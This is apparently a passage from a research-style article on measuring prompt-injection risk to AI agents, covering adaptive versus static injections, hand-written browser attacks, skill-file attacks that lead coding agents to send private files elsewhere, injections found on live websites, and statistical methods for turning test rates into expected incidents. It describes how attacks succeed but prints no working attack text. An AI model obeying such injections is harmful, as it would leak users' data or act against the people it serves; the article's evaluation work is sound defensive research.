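| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

How often a model followed the original injections (first column) poorly predicts how often it followed the revised ones (second column). GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 each followed only five or six of the original injections, but the revised ones succeeded against them at rates from 65% to 95%. Sonnet 5 followed the originals about four times as often as GPT-5.5 did, but the revised injections succeeded less than half as often against it.

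The overall rates mostly reflect answer-only goals. Judging from the percentages, about 700 of the 1,024 tasks had such a goal and 291 had a state-changing one. If the two kinds had been weighted equally, Sonnet 5's rate would have been 24% instead of 31%. The rates for state-changing goals are more relevant to someone worried about an agent sending money or leaking files, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2 is widest there.

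Some goals were easy against every model. The attacker succeeded on 314 tasks against Sonnet 5, and on 284 of those it also succeeded against all six other models. A different sample of tasks could therefore have given quite different rates.

Measured success also depends on how success is defined. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave each model one page with an unchanged injection and counted any movement towards the attacker's instruction. In another run, they asked the model whether the page contained an injection. Sonnet 5 both recognised the injection and followed it on 19.74% of pages, almost ten times its rate for fully meeting the attacker's goal in the sandbox. Part of that difference may come from the prompt, which told the agent to finish everything without asking for confirmation.

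Newer models varied just as much on this looser measure. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised and followed the injection on 15.83% of pages and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. The researchers did not run the revised attacks on either model.

### What repetition alone could achieve

The original injections had one try and the revised ones had up to 64, so the table mixes the effect of better text with the effect of more tries. Chen and colleagues don't report trying the original injections 64 times unchanged, but we can still calculate the highest score such a test could have produced.

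If an unchanged injection has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each independent try at task i, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^64 for 64 tries. This curve flattens as pᵢ rises, so for a given average p, the overall rate is highest when every task has the same chance. On average, 64 unchanged tries can therefore reach at most

1 − (1 − p)^64

For example, if an attack has a 1% chance of success per try on each of two tasks, 64 tries per task will succeed at least once on 47% of the tasks on average. If the chance is 2% on one task and zero on the other, the average one-try success rate is still 1%, but 64 tries per task will succeed at least once on only 36% of the tasks on average.

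For GPT-5.5, the limit is 27%, but the revised attacks reached 65%. For Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the limit is 31%, and the revised attacks reached 79% and 95% respectively. Revision clearly helped against all three models. The limits depend on very few successes, but allowing for that doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-5.5's true one-try rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, which would raise its limit to about 52%, still below 65%.

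The calculation is less useful when the one-try rate is higher, because the limit for 64 tries is then close to 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit is 85% and its measured rate is 93%, but chance variation in the one-try rate could explain the gap. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's limit is 93%, almost the same as its measured rate. After eight tries, however, its measured rate was 78.91%, and eight unchanged tries could have reached at most about 28%, so revision helped against this model too.

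Sonnet 5 is the unresolved case, because the 31% success rate of the revised attacks could reflect revision, repetition or both. Sixty-four unchanged tries could score anywhere from 2%, if the same 21 tasks succeeded on every try and all the others always failed, to the limit of 73%. Revision probably helped, since an injection that fails once against a resistant model often keeps failing, but the totals are not enough to confirm this.

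Running the missing comparison on 100 randomly chosen tasks would take at most 6,400 runs per model. Even trying the same injection ten times per task would show whether the failures were mostly due to chance or to injections that had almost no chance of working.

### A fresh start for every attempt

The researchers reset the sandbox to the same state before each attempt. This static condition makes the attempts comparable, but it also helps the attacker. The agent has no memory of earlier attacks, the user always makes the same request, and nobody reports the page. An attacker on a live site would have to wait for more agents to visit, with different requests, and usually could not read a full record of what each agent did.

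The test resembles an attacker's rehearsal more than the attack itself. An attacker can subscribe to the same agent, practise on private pages and publish only the text that works. The important measure is then how often that text works on other people's agents.

A success within 64 tries doesn't show how reliably the winning text works, because the search stops at the first success. A text with a 5% chance per try has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries (1 − 0.95^64). Kimi K2's 95% success rate could therefore come from very reliable texts or from texts that usually fail. Replaying each winning text several times, with different user requests, would distinguish the two.

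A defence can also look more useful against original injections than against revised ones. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on other pages from their collection and used it to screen pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. After 64 tries with revision, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks with the detector and 93.55% without it.

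The detector did raise the attacker's average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98. It also blocked 6.93% of harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. A developer who tested only the original injections would see most of the detector's drawbacks but greatly overestimate how well it works against an attacker who adapts.

### Published browser attacks rewritten by hand

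Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether attacks from earlier papers still work on newer models. Those papers reported success rates of 42% to 98%, which Saban says came mostly from retired models or from the most vulnerable model in each paper. "Retired" is partly an exaggeration, because although Saban's April 2026 list marks Claude 3.5 Sonnet as withdrawn, GPT-4o, the target of the 98% result, was still available.

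Saban wrote 56 attack templates because many of the original texts were not public. Ten of the templates were based on descriptions in earlier papers. The test, CUA-HANDCRAFTED, used eight small purpose-built websites, such as a bank and a staff portal. Most of its 793 runs used one-step tasks on older models. The results for newer models come from longer tasks, such as filling in a leave request.

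| Test | Models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, one-step browser tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 276 |
| Hand-written, one-step browser tasks | GPT-4o | 19 of 276 |
| Hand-written, longer browser tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 |
| Hand-written, with automatically searched endings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 100 |
| Hand-written coding attack, best method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 |
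| Hand-written coding attack, best method | GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 |

The result of 0 out of 140 needs two small corrections. By Saban's counts, four of those runs contained no attack. Saban also left out a banking task in which each model once obeyed a banner saying that the task was already complete. Saban's reason was that the stored correct balance was out of date, but that affects the score for the user's task, not whether the agent obeyed the banner. With the banking task included and the attack-free runs removed, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 152 runs, or 1.3%.

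This rate is still very low, but comparing it with 42% to 98% exaggerates the change. That range includes WASP's 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is the share of cases where the attack diverted the agent. The more comparable figure to Saban's is 6.0%, the share of all cases where the attack met the attacker's goal.

### Why the hand-written attacks failed

Saban's main explanation is that earlier attackers had used reinforcement learning to optimise their wording. This can produce strange text that models have not learned to reject, whereas hand-written attacks resemble the examples used in safety training. Saban tested this by adding endings produced by automated search to ten task-attack combinations, with five tries per combination on each model. All 100 attempts failed.

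The experiment does not support the explanation, since the injections found by search did no better than the hand-written ones. But it is only weak evidence against the explanation, because five rounds of random changes are a poor substitute for a model trained to write injections. Saban also argues that the experiment could not have tested the paper's conclusion, because either outcome would have fitted it.

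The results for GPT-4o are better evidence. A trained attacker had succeeded against it 98% of the time, while Saban's hand-written attacks succeeded in 6.9% of one-step runs. The model's age can't explain that gap because both tests used GPT-4o, but the tests also differed in their tasks, goals and software. Optimised wording can't explain all the earlier results, because WASP's attacks were hand-written too.

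The models may also have improved. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser tests, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. That is strong evidence of progress against the attacks Anthropic used, but it does not fully explain Saban's zeros. The hand-written attacks also failed in all 25 of the first longer runs on the older Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the templates may have been weak.

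Saban also varied the agent's instructions to find out where the resistance came from. One version told Sonnet 4.6 to follow any notices it saw on the page, and the attacks still failed. Saban concludes that the resistance is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The result suggests that the agent didn't depend on a warning in its prompt. But the test had only 24 runs across four prompts, and a safety filter on the provider's servers could produce the same result.

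### The same models in a coding test

Based on the coding results, Saban offers a second explanation, that developers have trained models to resist injections on web pages but not in other settings. In the coding test, the attacker writes a skill file, a document of instructions that a coding agent loads before it starts work. The agent then receives an ordinary request, such as saving recent changes, and the attacker uses the skill file to try to make it send private files elsewhere.

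On Sonnet 4.6, one attack method succeeded in all 40 runs and the other two failed in all 80 runs combined, so the paper's average of 33.3% doesn't match the success rate of any of the three. On GPT-5.4, the average over six methods was 66.8%. These results show that a model can resist one collection of browser attacks and still be easy to attack elsewhere.

The difference in these results may come from where the attack was placed rather than from whether the agent was browsing or coding. A coding agent is supposed to follow a skill file, whereas a browser agent is supposed to treat a web page as information. The Gemini models in the GitInject tests likewise obeyed an instruction file but not a pull request's description. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting the same attack in a web page that the coding agent reads and in an instruction file that the browser agent loads.

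The scoring and tools also changed between Saban's tests. Saban scored the browser test by looking for planted codes, addresses and actions, but used a language model to judge the coding runs. Saban checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with at least 90% of them, so a large scoring error is unlikely. The coding agent's commands went to a simulated tool with prepared replies, so no private files left a real machine, and the test doesn't measure success on a live system.

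Another experiment in the same paper shows that browser attacks still worked. Saban ran published attack pages from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench, unchanged. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 began to follow the attacker's instructions in 6 of 50 runs, including 1 of 30 with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with malicious emails or chat messages. Most of the agents stopped at a real login page, so these are attempts rather than completed attacks. Even so, the "0%" result applies to Saban's templates and tasks, not to browser agents in general.

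### How attack results go out of date

An attack success rate applies only to the attack text and model tested. It becomes too high when a provider releases a more resistant model, and replaying the old text gives too low a rate once attackers find better wording. Sonnet 4.5's rate of 49.36% is therefore a poor estimate for Sonnet 4.6, and Saban's result of zero is an equally poor estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

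Retired models make it hard to tell these changes apart. Saban had planned to run the hand-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used to measure several published rates, but Anthropic withdrew it first. Without that run, it is unclear how much of the drop came from newer models and how much from weaker attack text. Researchers could reduce this problem by including a model with downloadable weights in every study, since a provider can't withdraw copies that researchers have already downloaded.

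The attacks found on websites also change. Chen and colleagues dated each injection and found that role manipulation (text meant to give the agent a new role) rose from 21.4% of new injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. The number of combinations of attack type, position and goal they counted also grew, from 481 to 614 during 2026.

The growing total in the second finding does not prove that attackers are doing anything new, because continued sampling from an unchanging collection also turns up rare combinations. The shift towards role manipulation is better evidence, although a change in which sites people visited with the agent could also have caused it.

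### Injections counted on live websites

Several field reports from 2026 show that people plant injections on public websites. Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April, searched for familiar injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The researchers used a language model to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments and were unlikely to work.

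Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The report does not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. On these figures, explicit injections are still rare on the pages that Common Crawl saves, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents.

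Many of the injections aren't attacks on users. Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 as attempts to identify bots, and only 13 as attempts to extract secrets. Some had more than one purpose. More than half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which are sent with a page but not displayed on it, so an agent that reads only the displayed page would never see them.

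The crawl and the browser agent's records also cover different parts of the web. Almost a fifth of the real injections in *BrowseSafe++* came from shared documents or email, much of which a public crawler can't reach. A rate of eight pages per million therefore can't show how often an agent with access to someone's inbox would encounter an injection.

Saved pages also go out of date. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened pages that had contained injections in their main content three months earlier. About 34% of those injections were gone, or at least did not appear in the researchers' browser, but a test built from the October archive would still contain them.

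*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used records from the company's monitoring. It describes a page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI system approve a fraudulent advertisement. The researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real advertisement checker. They had little information about which injections succeeded, so they graded the attacks by the attacker's goal.

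Khodayari and colleagues replayed 100 real injections against 13 models in four page formats. The models were asked to summarise each page, and they followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 0.6% for commercial models with private weights and 4.2% for small open models. These rates are close to the 0.49% to 4.00% for original injections in *BrowseSafe++*, which used different tasks and models.

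The models followed 3.9% of injections when pages were given as plain text, but only 0.2% when they received the raw web response. Part of this gap is real, because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. But 25.8% of the runs with raw responses ended in an error, usually because the response was too long for the model. These runs count as failed attacks even though the model never had a chance to resist the injection.

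Both replays suggest that most injections now on websites would fail against most current models. Testing with fixed text is reasonable for this question because many website owners publish an instruction and leave it unchanged.

None of the field reports gives a success rate in real-world use, because they count injections. Calculating the rate would require the number of times agents read an injection and the number of times they then did what the attacker wanted. A crawler records the page but not who visits it, and a security company may see the visit but usually not what the agent did next.

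The company that runs an agent is in a better position to measure both. The records behind *BrowseSafe++* at least begin with pages that a real agent read, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages the agent read in total or what it did after reading the ones with injections.

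## Estimating risk in use from a test rate

A company with complete records of what its agents read and did could count successful attacks directly. Anyone else has to estimate the number from a test rate and several quantities the test did not measure.

### From one rate to a number of attacks

The expected number of successful attacks over a period of use is a product of four factors:

expected successes = N × P(arrives intact) × P(agent follows it) × P(harm is completed)

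N is the number of times the agent encounters an attack. Each probability applies only to the attacks that passed the previous step. An attack arrives intact if it reaches the model in working form, for example with its text unfiltered or its patch in the right place.

Suppose an email agent reads 10,000 messages a month and one in 1,000 contains an attack, which makes 10 attacks a month. If 60% of the attacks arrive intact, the agent follows 5% of those, and half of the attacks it follows end in harm, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15 a month, or 1.8 a year. If successes occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 83% (1 − e^−1.8).

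Most static tests measure only whether the agent follows the attack. The testers' choices often implicitly set the other factors to 1 or 0.

| Factor | Choices that set it to 1 | Choices that set it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | Starting the agent on the page with the attack | Leaving out the channel that carries the attack, such as group chats |
| Arrives intact | Keeping a patch in the position it was trained for | Freezing a page, so that a timed change never happens |
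| Agent follows it | None: the test measures this | None: the test measures this |
| Harm is completed | Counting a stated intention as a success | Leaving out something the harm requires, such as a saved access token |

Once someone knows the real value of a factor that was set to 1, they can easily correct the estimate. But a factor of 0 makes the whole product zero, and the only way to recover the true number is to run a new test in which the attack is possible.

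Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a browser test in 110 environments, chosen so that the agent always meets the attack, which sets the encounter factor to 1. Each environment allowed ten attempts. With safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. This is a rate per encounter, so a developer still needs N to estimate the number of incidents.

N is often the hardest factor to estimate. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million in a public web archive, and the models they tested followed 1.6% of a sample. At those rates, an agent would follow roughly one injection per 8 million pages it read. But an attacker who knows a user's email address can send as many attacks as they like. When Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to attack an email assistant, it received more than 6,000 messages.

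Multiplying averages taken across different sources can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of an agent's encounters are in email, where it follows 10% of attacks and completes 90% of those. The other half are on web pages, where it follows 2% and completes 10% of those. Multiplying the averages (6% and 50%) gives 3.0%, but the true rate is 4.6%, because the agent both follows more attacks in email and completes a larger share of the ones it follows there.

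### Reweighting by condition

If the attack success rate (ASR) depends on a condition such as screen position, the rate in use is a weighted average:

ASR in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is the ASR under each condition and w is the share of encounters in which that condition occurs.

In Liu and colleagues' *AgentHijack* placement control, the attack succeeded in 11 of 12 tries at the trained position and in none of 96 tries at eight others. If all nine positions are equally likely in use, the estimated success rate is 10.2%. If the trained position occurs once in 100 views and the attack always fails elsewhere, the estimate is 0.9%.

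The testers saw no successes in 96 tries at the other positions, but the true rate there could still be about 3%. Those positions account for 99% of views in the weighted estimate, so the overall rate could be about 4% rather than 0.9%. After weighting, they also account for most of the uncertainty, so more tries at the trained position would barely reduce it.

These hits count only the attacker's text, and in the main experiment 24% of such hits changed the computer. If that ratio held here, the estimates of 10.2% and 0.9% would fall to about 2.5% and 0.2%. The ratio ranged from zero to 63% across the five models, so an estimate for a particular model should use that model's ratio.

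Anthropic's system card gives an example of a commercial product for which reweighting matters. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The security firm Gray Swan tested this arrangement with an automated attacker in 40 coding scenarios. The overall attack success rate was 9.26%, but Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. The rate was 9.77% on those requests and zero on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

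A developer whose requests went to the older model only 10% of the time might therefore expect an ASR of about 1%. That estimate assumes each model's rate would stay the same when the mix changed, but the classifier doesn't choose requests at random and may have sent the older model the ones with the most effective attacks. A later test with a stronger attacker makes this less worrying, since none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack there either.

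### What zero successes allow

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Saban applies this to the 140 longer browser runs with no successful attacks and gets an upper bound of 2.60%. At that rate, 100,000 similar encounters would produce about 2,600 successful attacks. Testers who want only an upper limit can use 5% in place of 2.5%, which gives about 2.1%. This limit is roughly 3/n.

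With the corrected count of 2 in 152 runs, which includes the banking task, the upper bound rises to 4.7%.

The bound also assumes independent runs. Saban's last 40 runs used only two tasks, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks than 40 runs on 40 tasks would be. If the 140 runs formed 14 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the formula for related attacks in the AgentDojo section would give an effective number of about 25 runs, and the bound would rise to more than 13%. This correlation is invented. Saban's results can't be used to estimate the real one, because every run had the same outcome and the results therefore don't show whether some tasks are easier to attack than others.

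To bring the upper bound on the attack success rate down to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 37,000 independent runs without a successful attack. Few research groups can afford that many, but members of the public sometimes make the attempts for free.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a test of an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a real Gmail account. Attackers sent 6,000 emails trying to make it reveal a secret file, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per email would be about 0.06%.

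The attack attempts were not independent. The assistant at first handled emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later changed the setup so that it read each email in a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Both effects would make the measured ASR lower than the rate for a single attack email in an ordinary inbox. The assistant was also instructed not to reply to emails, and replying was the most obvious way to send out the secret.

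Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to encounters like those in the test. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded across 200 attempts in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking.

### One try and many tries

System cards increasingly report two rates, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A developer can predict the number of successes by multiplying the number of attempts by the rate per attempt, even if the attempts are not independent. But the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios.

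The results from the 40 coding scenarios show how different the two rates can be. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The models in the table had extended thinking on and no extra protection against prompt injection. The last column shows the share of scenarios in which we would expect at least one attack to succeed if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal chances |
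|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (68%) | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 45% |

Only about 24 of 8,000 attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, all in seven scenarios. In each of the other 33, all 200 attempts failed. Fable 5.1 was about 31 times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when measured by attempts, but only four times when measured by scenarios. The ratio by attempts is the better guide for someone expecting many single attempts, and the ratio by scenarios is better for someone facing an attacker who keeps trying.

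Models can rank differently depending on whether we count successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In a similar test with 14 computer-use scenarios, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference as noise, but the same reversal could occur with larger numbers.

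Results at several numbers of tries show how quickly the chance of success grows:

| Model and test | One try | More tries | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |

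The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured rate after ten tries is close to what we would expect if every try had the same chance of success. After 100 tries it is far lower than that because, as in CAISI's tests, some cases are much harder than others. For Opus 5, the cumulative success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of tries up to 15, but extending that trend to 200 tries would probably overestimate the rate.

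The 78.6% rate for Opus 4.6 may rest on only 14 scenarios. Eleven successes out of 14 would give 78.6%, and eight out of 14 would give the 57.1% that VentureBeat reports with safeguards. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If this one did too, the 95% confidence interval for 78.6% runs from about 49% to 95%, even with thousands of attempts.

Scores for the same number of attempts can also change between system cards. In July 2026, The Decoder reported an ASR of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8%. By then, the reported set had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests let an older model answer some requests. Anthropic found that passing requests to the older model did not weaken resistance on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

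### Measuring the effect of freezing

Most of the comparisons in earlier sections changed several things at once. A paired test could isolate the effect of a single static condition. Testers would run the same agent, task and attack twice, once with the condition frozen and once with only that condition varied. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that also isolates one variable.

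To test a changing layout, the testers could record real visits to a site and draw the varied layouts from those recordings. They should choose the tasks before seeing any results, score the frozen and varied versions by the same rule, and mix the order of the runs in case the provider updates the model during the test. Repeating some of the frozen runs would show how much the ASR varies by chance.

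The result for each task is the attack success rate (ASR) with the condition varied minus the ASR with it frozen. The average of these differences estimates the effect of freezing, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The sample size is the number of tasks rather than runs because ten runs of one task mostly provide information about that task.

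Suppose testers run 20 tasks ten times in each condition. On the frozen page, the attack always succeeds on 12 tasks and always fails on eight. On the changing page, the attack also fails every time on four of those 12. The ASR falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the testers treat all 400 runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 10 to 30 points. If they treat each task as a single observation, the interval is about 1 to 39 points.

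The wider interval is the appropriate one because the whole drop comes from four tasks. Running each task 100 times would narrow the first interval but provide no evidence about other tasks. Pairing still reduced the standard error to 9 points, from the roughly 16 it would have been if the testers had used a different set of 20 tasks for each condition.

Testers also need to check that the condition changed. Gray Swan found that some Claude runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting in Anthropic's software had changed. A paired comparison of those runs would have seemed to show that thinking made little or no difference. Testers could catch many such errors by saving the settings and a screenshot from every run.

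This design tests one fixed attack, but an attacker who knows that the page changes would prepare for those changes. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison with an attack, such as WebMirage, that is trained on changing pages.

### Average use and the worst page

All these estimates depend on how often each condition occurs, but an attacker can choose the conditions. In the placement example, the average ASR is 0.9% if the patch lands in its trained position once in 100 views. An attacker who controls the page can put it there every time, so the rate that applies is 11 in 12, or about 92%.

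An attack can have a low average ASR and still succeed every time under rare conditions. If it always works on 1% of pages and never works on the rest, its average ASR is 1%, well below Saban's upper bound. A test of 140 randomly chosen pages would include no vulnerable pages about 24% of the time (0.99^140). An attacker who finds a vulnerable page can send every victim to it.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a real contrast of this kind. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

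Rehberger's percentage is imprecise because the sample was small, but the result leaves no doubt that the agent was vulnerable. It doesn't show that the commissioned test was wrong, because the confidence interval for that test's 720 runs applies only to attacks like those in its 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's attack was new. Heaton similarly treats such scores as narrow claims rather than dishonest ones.

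Gray Swan's two automated attackers provide a cleaner comparison, because they faced the same 40 coding scenarios with the same number of attempts. The stronger one had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Switching from the weaker to the stronger attacker raised the ASR from 2.68% to 90.93% on Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% on Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 went from having the lower ASR to having the higher one. Reweighting the weaker attacker's results could not have predicted this change.

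Anthropic considers the stronger test more favourable to attackers than the conditions it expects in practice. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used for scoring and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to use the 90.93% rate to forecast ordinary incidents, but the rate is more relevant when an attacker can buy the same agent and practise in private.

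The average is the right figure when nobody chooses the conditions with a particular agent in mind. For example, it is suitable for forecasting how often agents will follow instructions left on public web pages, or how often an advert will accidentally move under a click. A company with millions of users can also use it to estimate how many incidents its staff will handle, as long as it updates the rate when attackers change their methods.

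The worst case is the right figure when an attacker can choose the target and a single success would do serious or permanent damage. For example, a company should consider what a determined attacker could achieve before it lets an agent with the password to its customer database read emails from strangers. Testing can only establish a minimum for the worst case, because a more damaging attack than any the testers found may exist.

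Many agents face both untargeted and targeted attacks, and their developers can estimate the risk from each separately. Suppose an agent faces 990 untargeted attacks with an ASR of 1% and ten targeted ones with an ASR of 60%. The expected number of successes is 9.9 from the untargeted attacks and 6 from the targeted ones. The targeted attacks are 1% of the encounters but account for 38% of the successes, and probably more of the damage, since those attackers chose what to steal.
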